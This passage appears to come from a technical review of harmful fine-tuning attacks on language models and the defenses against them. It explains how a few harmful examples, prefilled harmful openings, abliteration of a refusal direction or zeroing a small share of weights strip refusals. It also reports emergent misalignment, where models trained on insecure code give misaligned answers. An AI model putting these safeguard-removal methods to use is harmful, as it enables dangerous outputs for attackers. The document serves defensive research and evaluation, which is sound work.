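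Ordinary customers may not face this risk, mainly because most of the training data was synthetic and consistently bad. In the OpenAI experiments, the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect data. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The effect also seemed easy to reverse, since 200 benign examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code.

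A later experiment makes that repair look less complete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behavior. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, it again gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

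## Why a few training steps undo safety training, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of the safety training that Meta had given Llama 2-Chat using about 100,000 examples. Researchers have tried to explain this by studying the model's errors, the first words of its answers, its internal activations and its weights. Most of their explanations are compatible, but a few lead to different predictions.

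### Forgetting and revival

In their sentiment-labeling experiment, Huang and colleagues tracked the alignment loss, the model's average error on the safe answers from its safety training. This loss rose with the share of harmful data in the customer's dataset. In a copy of the model without safety training, it started high and stayed high. Training on harmful data lowered the model's loss on harmful examples, including unseen ones, while training on sentiment labels alone raised it slightly. Huang and colleagues describe these changes as forgetting alignment knowledge and reviving harmful knowledge.

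They also measured embedding drift, which is how far the model's internal representations of the safety examples move during fine-tuning. In *Vaccine* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, drift began to climb after about 1,000 training steps and the alignment loss after about 1,500. The researchers conjectured that drift is the main cause of forgetting. The order of the two increases is consistent with this, but drift also rose somewhat in the copy without safety training, which had no safe behavior to forget, so drift partly measures how much any training has changed the model.

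*Booster* (2024) attributes the damage to the falling harmful loss rather than to drift. The two accounts are compatible, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) treats drift and harmful weight changes as separate quantities and combines a defense against each. Both accounts describe what happens to the errors, but neither explains why so few steps are enough.

### A toy calculation

A much simplified model helps explain the speed. Suppose that a model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by complying or by refusing, and that it has a score for each. The probability that it complies is

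p = 1 / (1 + e^(r − c))

where r is the refusal score and c the compliance score. If r is 4 and c is 0, then p = 1/(1 + 54.6), or about 1.8%.

When this model is fine-tuned on an answer that complies, the error is −log p. Raising c reduces the error at a rate of 1 − p, and raising r increases it at the same rate. A training step of size 0.5 therefore raises c by 0.5 × (1 − p) and lowers r by the same amount. In the first step 1 − p is 0.98, so each score moves by 0.49 and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.02. Repeating the calculation gives the following values.

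| Steps taken | Compliance score | Refusal score | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 3.03 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.59 | 23.6% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2.21 | 39.8% |
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 54.7% |

Each step causes both forgetting and revival, because it lowers the score for refusing and raises the score for complying. The scores change most when the model is most certain to refuse, since 1 − p, where p is the probability of complying, is then close to 1. Firm refusals therefore give little protection against training. The probability of complying rises slowly at first. The first step changes the scores the most but adds only 3 percentage points to the probability, while the fifth adds 15.

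The real curve is steeper than the toy example's. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful pairs and found attack success rates of 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The toy example's step size is arbitrary, so only the general shape of the curves is comparable.

The toy model is much simpler than a real language model, whose scores for every request depend on the same billions of weights. Training a real model on one request therefore changes its answers to others. The toy has only one request, so it can't show why ten examples affect hundreds of different questions, and it has no other abilities for training to damage. It also treats the whole answer as one choice, which assumes that a complete harmful answer is ready as soon as the model stops refusing. If safety training had also made every later word of that answer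 improbable, fine-tuning would have much more to reverse.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They measured how differently each pair predicted the next token at every position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

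The first words of an answer strongly affect the rest. Llama 2-Chat 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. The pretrained Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

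Common training methods encourage this shortcut. The refusals people write for supervised training don't begin with half of a harmful answer. Preference training rewards or penalizes answers the model produces itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. Training then does little to change what would follow one. In the extreme case, safety training gives the whole harmful answer probability zero by making only its first token impossible, and the rest of the answer would still be certain to follow that token.

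Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama 2-Chat continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0% after forty. Fine-tuning on harmful pairs also changed the model's predictions most at the first tokens, where the errors and gradients were largest. These results fit He and colleagues' conjecture that training on lists weakens refusals by replacing the usual apology with a list number.

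The shallowness of safety training is only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The model also lost less safety after benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke it, though with lower success rates in several cases. A training objective that limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer protected the model better during fine-tuning.

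How far into an answer safety training reaches also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that introduces the data in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly on average across three models. Standard training also had some effect at that depth, so "shallow" means that safety training acts most strongly on the first tokens, not that it acts only there.

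### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it holds an activation for each token, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched these activations for whatever controls refusal. They used 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction r, the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they calculated

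x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x is the amount of that direction in x. If x were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), x′ would be (0, 4), because the calculation removes the component along r and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the direction changes the models' behavior.

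Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along the refusal direction. It cost less than $5 in computing for a 70B model and, unlike the fine-tuning attacks, required no examples of harmful answers. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

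The edit didn't remove all refusals. Edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its standard system prompt and to 22.6% with it, while the prompt made little difference to edited Qwen models. This suggests that Llama 2 has other mechanisms for refusing. The prompt offers little protection in practice, though, because anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks the model can't do. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026),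 a study of safety across languages. Researchers still use the original averaging method on newer models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Abliteration changes each matrix it edits by only rank 1, so the smallest possible LoRA adapter could hold the edit. A few steps of harmful fine-tuning could plausibly find a similar change, but abliteration's success doesn't prove that they do. Attackers have since tried abliteration on models with special defenses.

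### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusals depend on. One of their methods multiplies each weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight. The result estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. They scored the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B separately on refusals and on ordinary instructions, then selected those that mattered for refusals but had little effect on ordinary instructions.

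These made up about 3% of the weights. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to more than 90%, while general ability changed little. Safety training had therefore affected a small share of the model, though in the 7B model that share is still some 200 million weights.

Wei and colleagues froze these safety-critical weights during fine-tuning, but this protected against only minor changes to the model. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. This is some of the best evidence that attacks don't just delete what safety training added.

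### The safety basin

Others have studied what happens as a model moves away from its safety-trained weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, started from a safety-trained model with weights θ, chose a random direction d and calculated

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where α sets how far the weights move and S is the share of 80 harmful requests that the changed model doesn't refuse. They scaled d to match the size of the weights in each layer. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral models, S stayed almost flat for small α and then jumped, so they describe the safe region as a basin. General ability declined gradually from the start.

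The edge of the basin may look sharper than it is because Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token. Under that rule, the toy model would refuse every time through the fourth step and comply every time after the fifth, although its scores change smoothly.

Peng and colleagues measured the safety basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. Llama 3 8B scored best, followed by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Before any change to their weights, the four models complied with 0.19% to 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test barely distinguished them. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher VISAGE scores were safer after fine-tuning. They also found that adding safe examples to harmful fine-tuning data kept a model inside the basin.

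A few training steps can move a model out of the safety basin, even though they change the weights only slightly and the basin tolerates large random changes. In *AsFT*, Yang and colleagues examined the direction of the change. They defined an alignment direction as the safety-trained weights minus the pretrained ones. Moving Llama 2 7B along it largely preserved safety, but small movements in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly destroyed it. The basin is therefore narrow in the directions that matter most to an attacker.

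Yang and colleagues found that the harmful direction and the alignment direction were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.0006. If fine-tuning simply reversed safety training, the similarity would be near −1. They consider the result significant because random directions had a similarity of about 0.0085. But both numbers are close to zero, as is usual in a space with billions of dimensions, and the alignment direction includes everything that turned the pretrained model into a chat model, not only safety training. The direct measurements of how quickly safety fell are more convincing than the angle.

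### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes this weakness to safety datasets being tiny compared with pretraining data. It measures how well a model has learned a dataset by how much the model can compress it, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. In the paper's theory, further training worsens compression more on small datasets than on large ones. The model therefore tends to forget its safety training first and return toward its pretrained behavior, a tendency the researchers call elasticity.

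They found that the effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. However, the theory assumes a particular statistical distribution that they think needs more testing, and they couldn't afford to check the effect through all of pretraining and safety training. Elasticity could explain why benign data can weaken safety, since the disturbance need not contain anything harmful. It doesn't explain as easily why 100 harmful examples do far more damage than thousands of mathematics problems, because that requires the content of the new data to matter too.

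### How ordinary training collides with safety

In a paper from early 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models produce on safety examples with those from mathematics and code. The safety gradients lay mostly in a few directions, while the task gradients spread over many more. The two kinds of gradient often pointed partly against each other, so a training step that improved the task also weakened safety. A single safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. This fits the idea that refusing is a simple behavior, which training can add or remove without changing much else.

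*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that training updates that start at right angles to the directions safety depends on don't stay that way, because the curvature of the task's error gradually bends the training path into weights that matter for safety. This would undermine some researchers' hope that keeping the two separate can preserve safety. The paper concludes that the alignment loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16.

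Zhang and colleagues didn't find such rapid growth. Training Llama 3.1 8B for ten epochs instead of five raised its attack success rate from 7.6% to 9.4% on school mathematics and from 28.5% to 36.4% on code. In both cases, the increase over the initial rate of 1.5% grew by only about 30%. Attack success rate is a different quantity from alignment loss and can't exceed 100%, so these results neither refute nor support the law.

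*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. Many heads direct much of their attention to one token, often the first. Liu and colleagues counted the heads that did this more strongly on harmful answers than on refusals. In one experiment with an existing defense, the count rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data went from zero to one half. They argue that these heads help cause the harm, but their evidence is unclear because they report in one place that switching the heads off reduces harmful answers and in another that it increases them.

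### Which explanations can be true together

Several explanations probably describe the same event at different points in the model. If refusals depend on a few directions in the activations, and those directions mostly affect the first tokens, then a small change to the weights can switch the model from refusing to complying. The switch would raise the alignment loss and lower the loss on harmful examples. This is consistent with the safety basin, which describes how far the weights can move before the switch happens.

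The explanations differ on whether the weight change overwrites the original safety mechanism or bypasses it. Forgetting suggests that training overwrites it, while the freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues and the nearly right angle found by Yang and colleagues suggest that training can bypass it. Both may happen, and how much of each may depend on the attack. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Leong and colleagues in which training on openly harmful examples mainly disturbed a model's early layers, while training on conversations that teach an obedient identity disturbed later ones.

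Zhang and colleagues find that task and safety gradients conflict during benign fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses a curvature argument to predict that safety will degrade even when the first updates don't affect it. Removing the conflicting part of each update should preserve safety if Zhang's account is complete, but should fail over long training if the curvature argument is right. Zhang and colleagues report that their version of this method held up under long training, which favors their account, though they tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

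The elasticity and basin findings also suggest opposite effects of model size on how well safety training holds. *Language Models Resist Alignment* reports that larger models revert more strongly, while Peng and colleagues found wider basins in larger models. Both findings can be correct because the basin is measured with random changes to the weights, which differ from training, but a developer who relied on only one of them would misjudge the effect of scale.

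### What safety training leaves in place

Nearly all of these explanations share the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Abliteration is the best evidence for this, because it adds no harmful answers, so everything an edited model writes must come from what was already in its weights. Supplying the first words of an answer reveals harmful content without changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who trained a model to be less toxic and then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights. In the GPT-4 attack of 2023, the training answers came from a weaker model, yet GPT-4 kept its advantage on general tests.

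Models may also keep their ability to recognize harm. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally start the assistant's turn into a harmful answer and read the model's activations there, this signal is clearer later in the answer. Safety training can therefore have a shallow effect on what a model writes even when its recognition of harm runs deeper.

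Most of the evidence against the idea shows that it is incomplete. Emergent misalignment appears even in models that never learned to refuse, so fine-tuning can do more than release behavior that safety training held back. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning also creates new pathways, which would be another addition to the idea. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suppressed harmful text well past the opening of a response, so hiding knowledge behind a refusal may be a weakness of common methods that better training could reduce.

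As in the 2023 studies, compliance scores also don't show whether dangerous instructions would work. The general tests cover school subjects and common sense, which safety training has little reason to suppress. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that the willingness to answer returns, along with general ability, than that the model had accurate dangerous knowledge all along. If a model never learned a dangerous subject in pretraining, removing its refusals can't supply that knowledge, and an attacker would have to teach it.

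## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning, 2022 to 2026

If safety training mostly hides dangerous abilities, a developer can try to make them harder to recover before releasing the model. An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training so that the model behaves normally for ordinary users but resists, or breaks, when someone fine-tunes it for harm. Hosted services can use the same methods. The idea predates the October 2023 attacks by about a year.

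### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the existing ways to prevent misuse of published models and found gaps in all of them. Export controls on chips make pretraining harder but do little to stop small-scale fine-tuning. Licenses bind only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Users can remove the safety filter from open software by deleting a few lines of code. Someone had already fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post there.

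Henderson and colleagues proposed task blocking, which means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is harder than starting from scratch, while it stays useful for other tasks. The defender can make the adversary need more examples, or make training converge more slowly so that it takes more computing. The researchers assumed that the adversary would try many training settings and keep the best result.

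Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates several steps of the adversary's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the error on the harmful task stays high throughout. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a model similar to BERT, an early Google language model, from learning to identify people's gender, while the model could still learn to classify their professions. A simpler adversarial penalty without the simulated fine-tuning did not make the adversary's task much harder. The harmful task was text classification, which is very different from answering dangerous questions, but most later methods also simulated the attack.

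### What counts as a successful defense

After the 2023 attacks, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions that a defended, or "immunized", model should meet. The central one is resistance. In its strong form, it requires that

f(M*ₜ, D) ≤ φ for every number of training steps t

Here M*ₜ is the defended model after t steps of the attack, D is the harmful dataset, f is a measure of harmfulness and φ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept. Weak resistance only requires the attacker to take many steps before crossing φ, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama 2-Chat took five steps. A defense that raised this to 500 would be a hundredfold improvement, but the attack would still be cheap.

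Stability means the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks and is no easier to jailbreak. Generalization means the defense holds against harmful data the defender never saw, whether on the same subject or a different one. Trainability means the model learns harmless new tasks in about as many steps as before. Rosati and colleagues made trainability optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They warned, however, that people with harmless purposes would then have a reason to undo the defense.

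They also recommended attacking with large datasets, many epochs and a full range of learning rates, from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. The defended model should end up no more harmful than the original was before the attack. They accepted a weaker result, in which the defended model is less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, as an early research goal but not as a real defense. Most results published since then are of this weaker kind. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or direct weight editing.

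### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses, twelve of them from 2025 or later, by their goals and by their mathematics. Anchoring defenses try to keep the harmful loss high during an attack. Self-destruction defenses let the harmful loss fall but try to make the model lose its general ability at the same time. All fifteen start from the same quantity:

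L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is the model's error on refusals of harmful prompts, and L_c is its error on ordinary tasks. Minimizing L_c keeps the released model useful. The defenses add different terms to the sum of L_s and L_c, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce these terms to four templates, in which L_h is the harmful loss.

### A basin around the released weights

L(θ) = max L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ), with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ

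δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the defender prepares for, and λ is the weight on the second term. The maximum is reached at the change in Δ that does the most damage. Minimizing this quantity therefore makes the model safe across a neighborhood, similar to widening the safety basin that Peng and colleagues measured.

Vaccine applies the changes to the model's activations, because its inventors blamed embedding drift for the loss of safety. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* gives the procedure for one training step. The software runs the model on a safety example and calculates g, the gradient of the error with respect to the output h of each attention layer. It then computes

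δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and ρ sets the size of the disturbance. If g were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and with ρ = 2 the disturbance would be (1.2, 1.6). The software runs the model again with h + δ in place of h and updates the weights from this second run. The model thus learns to refuse even when its internal representations move in the worst direction. Vaccine doubles the number of passes per step but needs no harmful training data.

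T-Vaccine, a related method, disturbs only the layers where harmful data produces the largest gradients. VAA disturbs the weights and gives more attention to the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. LoX needs no further training and moves the weights further in the main directions in which safety training had already moved them. All of these methods prepare the model for weight changes of limited size, and an attacker can exceed that size by training for longer.

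### Removing harmful information

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

The minus sign makes training raise the harmful loss. R_purge penalizes useful structure in the model's activations on the harmful dataset D_h, and β and α weight the terms.

RepNoise, by an overlapping group to the one that wrote the immunization conditions, pushes these activations toward random noise. To measure how far they still are from noise, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of points through a similarity function k. In its squared form,

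MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(a, n)

where a and a′ are activations on harmful examples and n and n′ are random draws. If the activations are indistinguishable from noise, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If related requests produce similar activations, the first average is high. With averages of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each training step draws fresh noise, measures this distance and changes the weights to reduce it, along with the refusal error.

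RepNoise tries to remove the information about harmful questions that ordinary safety training leaves in a model's activations. Without that information, a harmful training example gives the attacker's software little indication of which weights to change. But RepNoise can remove only the structure present when the defender trains the model, and only on harmful subjects for which the defender has data. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test any method based purely on this approach. They cite another group's finding that a different random seed or training program was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations of RepNoise and of TAR, a method based on simulated attacks.

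### Simulating the attacker

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

The defender runs a short attack on a copy of the model to get the attacked weights θ′, and uses a penalty R to specify the properties those weights should have. MLAC is one method of this kind.

Booster simulates a single step. It calculates the harmful gradient g_h, moves the weights a fixed distance ε in the direction that makes harmful answers more probable, and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss:

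θ′ = θ − ε g_h / ‖g_h‖

R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)

If the harmful loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2, the penalty is 0.8. If it falls only to 3.9, the penalty is 0.1. Booster therefore targets the attacker's progress, not the level of the harmful loss. In practice, it recomputes the harmful gradient at θ′ as g̃_h and updates the model with g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h), where g_s is the gradient on the safety examples. This takes three gradients per step instead of one.

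TAR, a method for building tamper-resistant safeguards, simulates a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the refusal version of TAR, which has an inner loop of 64 harmful training steps. Every fourth step, TAR measures a preference loss, which is low when the partly attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The outer loop then updates the original weights to lower this loss at all 16 points, while another term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. TAR uses three simulated attackers with different learning rates so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one.

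TAR simulates attacks better than Booster does, but it discards each 64-step simulated attack after one defense step, so even 250 defense steps require 16,000 attack steps. Real attackers can also train for much longer than 64 steps.

### Tying harm to a loss of ability

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when progress on the harmful data D_h damages performance on those tasks. SEAM does this by training the harmful gradient g_h and the gradient on ordinary tasks, g_c, to oppose each other. If an attacker takes one step of size η on harmful data, the effect on the ordinary tasks is approximately

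L_c(θ − η g_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η ⟨g_h, g_c⟩

He and colleagues used the same approximation to find harmless examples that weaken safety. Suppose that η is 0.1, g_h is (1, 0) and g_c is (0.6, 0.8). The product in angle brackets is 0.6, so the attacker's step also lowers the model's loss on ordinary tasks by about 0.06. If training has turned g_c to (−0.6, 0.8), the same step raises that loss by about 0.06. At each training step, SEAM compares the two gradients and changes the weights to turn them further apart. This requires information about how the gradients depend on the weights, which takes more computation than an ordinary step. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises its loss on harmful examples, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning, which does more damage to the model.

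The calculation holds for a small step from the released weights. After many steps the gradients have changed and may no longer be opposed. An attacker could also train on ordinary data to repair the lost ability.

SDD creates a similar trap through its training data. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that an attacker who undoes this habit should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP has the same aim but uses simulated attacks. It takes one simulated harmful step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in general conversation. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a model defended with CTRAP, it became much more harmful but did not collapse, and its score on general tests fell from 57.4% to 50.1%.

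### What rival groups measured

Much of the evidence comparing these methods comes from researchers who tested them against their own. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested Vaccine and Booster on Llama 2 7B. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces PATCHER, tested Vaccine, Booster and TAR on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Both attacks used 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The attacker in *Antibody* trained a LoRA adapter, while the attacker in the PATCHER paper trained all the weights. The table compares the methods with ordinary safety training, and its last two columns give the overhead measured in the PATCHER paper.

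| Safety training | Harmful score, Llama 2 7B | Attack success rate, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 56.0% | 1.00 hours | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 72.6% | 1.33 hours | 36 GB |
| Booster | 9.1% | 57.4% | 3.32 hours | 54 GB |
| TAR | not tested | 91.2% | 2.50 hours | 71 GB |

Vaccine worked better when few of the customer's examples were harmful. At 5%, it lowered Llama 2's harmful score from 10.7% to 7.2%, but at 25% the score was slightly higher than after ordinary safety training.

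Booster was clearly useful against the LoRA attack, and it also raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 10.9% to 16.3%. But when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the mathematics with everyday instructions, the harmful score was 36.9% with Booster and 39.5% without it. Against an attacker who trained all the weights, Booster made no difference to safety. After a similar attack mixed with Alpaca data, the Booster model scored 14.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 25%, so the Booster model probably failed to give valid answers to many questions.

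These are hard tests for the older methods, and a group has less reason to tune a rival's method well than its own, though the PATCHER researchers tried eight settings for Vaccine and sixteen for Booster. They gave TAR only 250 defense steps, to match the amount of training the other methods received, which may explain part of its poor result. For Llama 3 8B, they used the model that TAR's developers had published. After the attack, that model fulfilled 80.8% of the requests in AdvBench, the test set used for the Qwen results above, compared with 90.7% for a model with ordinary safety training. On BeaverTails, another set of requests, the TAR model did worse, fulfilling 64.8% compared with 48.3% for ordinary training.

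### Combining defenses

Vaccine protects a model's activations and Booster protects its weights, so a model might benefit from both. In September 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combined them in a method called VaccineBooster, which needs about four passes per training step. The researchers safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 examples and attacked it with 500 harmful ones. Before the attack, every version refused all the test requests.

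| Defense | Requests refused after the attack | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

The researchers suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content of the answers safer, while Booster mainly preserves refusals. They present this trade-off as a pattern to check. The test used only ten requests, so the gap between 50% and 20% is three answers, and when they repeated the VaccineBooster run with the same settings, the model refused 40% of the requests. The experiment also didn't include a model with only ordinary safety training, so it can't show how much any of the three defenses helped.

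### Antibody

Antibody is a defense for hosted services that acts during both safety training and the customer's fine-tuning. During safety training, Nguyen and colleagues try to place the model where the harmful loss is flat, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. They define sharpness as

L_sharp(θ) = L_h(θ) − min L_h(φ), with the minimum taken over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ

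They estimate the minimum with a single step, so this becomes Booster's penalty under another name. The difference is in how much the penalty counts. Booster uses a constant λ, while Antibody recalculates it at every step:

λₜ = max(0, (aₜ − ⟨∇L_sharp, ∇L_align⟩) / ‖∇L_sharp‖²)

Here aₜ is the minimum progress toward flatness that each step must make. λₜ is zero if the ordinary safety update already makes that much progress, and otherwise is just large enough to make up the shortfall. Another term trains the model to keep giving a generic refusal after one simulated harmful fine-tuning step.

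In the second stage, the provider gives each of the customer's examples a weight based on the model's own judgment. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y and a generic refusal y_r, the software calculates

r = log(π(y | x) / π(y_r | x))

Each example's weight is e^(r/τ) divided by the sum of e^(r/τ) over its batch, where τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If τ is 1 and a batch consists of an ordinary example with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −2, the ordinary example gets 98.2% of the weight and the harmful one 1.8%. The gap widens during training as the model assigns higher probability to the customer's ordinary answers.

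On Llama 2 7B, with 1,000 mathematics examples, 20% of them harmful, Antibody cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 1.2%. Its flatness penalty alone reduced the score to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. Much of the protection therefore comes from a stage that the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't control. Across four customer tasks, the average harmful score fell from 33.6% to 7.0%, but for everyday instructions it was still 24.2%, and accuracy on that task fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. The harmful score also rose sharply at the highest learning rate tested.

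The weights depend on the model's tendency to refuse, so they should be least effective against harmful data that doesn't trigger refusals. Models rarely refuse the prompts in Qi's identity conversations, for example.

### Flat or badly shaped?

Other researchers have tried to slow attackers by changing the curvature of the harmful loss. Gradient descent is slow when a loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, because a step small enough not to overshoot in the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposed making this ratio large for harmful tasks. It analyzed linear models in which the attacker trains only a final layer, a much simpler case than fine-tuning a language model.

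*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that a large condition number is not enough to resist harmful fine-tuning. A small example supports this. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), which has a condition number of 100, and training starts at a = 1 and b = 1. With a step size of 0.01, one step moves a to 0 and b to 0.99, and the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.49. Progress is then slow, since b takes 69 steps to halve, but the attacker has already removed 99% of the loss. The paper therefore adds a flat region around the released weights, so that the harmful gradients there are also small. It reports greater resistance in both hosted and open-weight settings, with ordinary usefulness largely intact.

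### Scaling up the simulated attacker

PATCHER addresses the main expense of TAR by using each simulated attack many times. In each of 15 rounds, the software attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps, training all its weights on harmful data. It records the total change in the weights, δ, which the researchers call the attack vector. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

L_def(θ) = α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

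where L is the error on safe answers and α, normally 0.5, balances the attacked model against the unattacked one. The defense takes 4,500 attack steps in all. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million.

The researchers support this with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, compared with the ideal gradient for resisting the real attack:

relative error ≤ η (M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)) + terms of order η²

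T_test and T_train are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradients relative to the safe ones. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. The first term still grows with every step of the real attack, so the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer, even if the simulation is equally long. The proof also assumes the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation.

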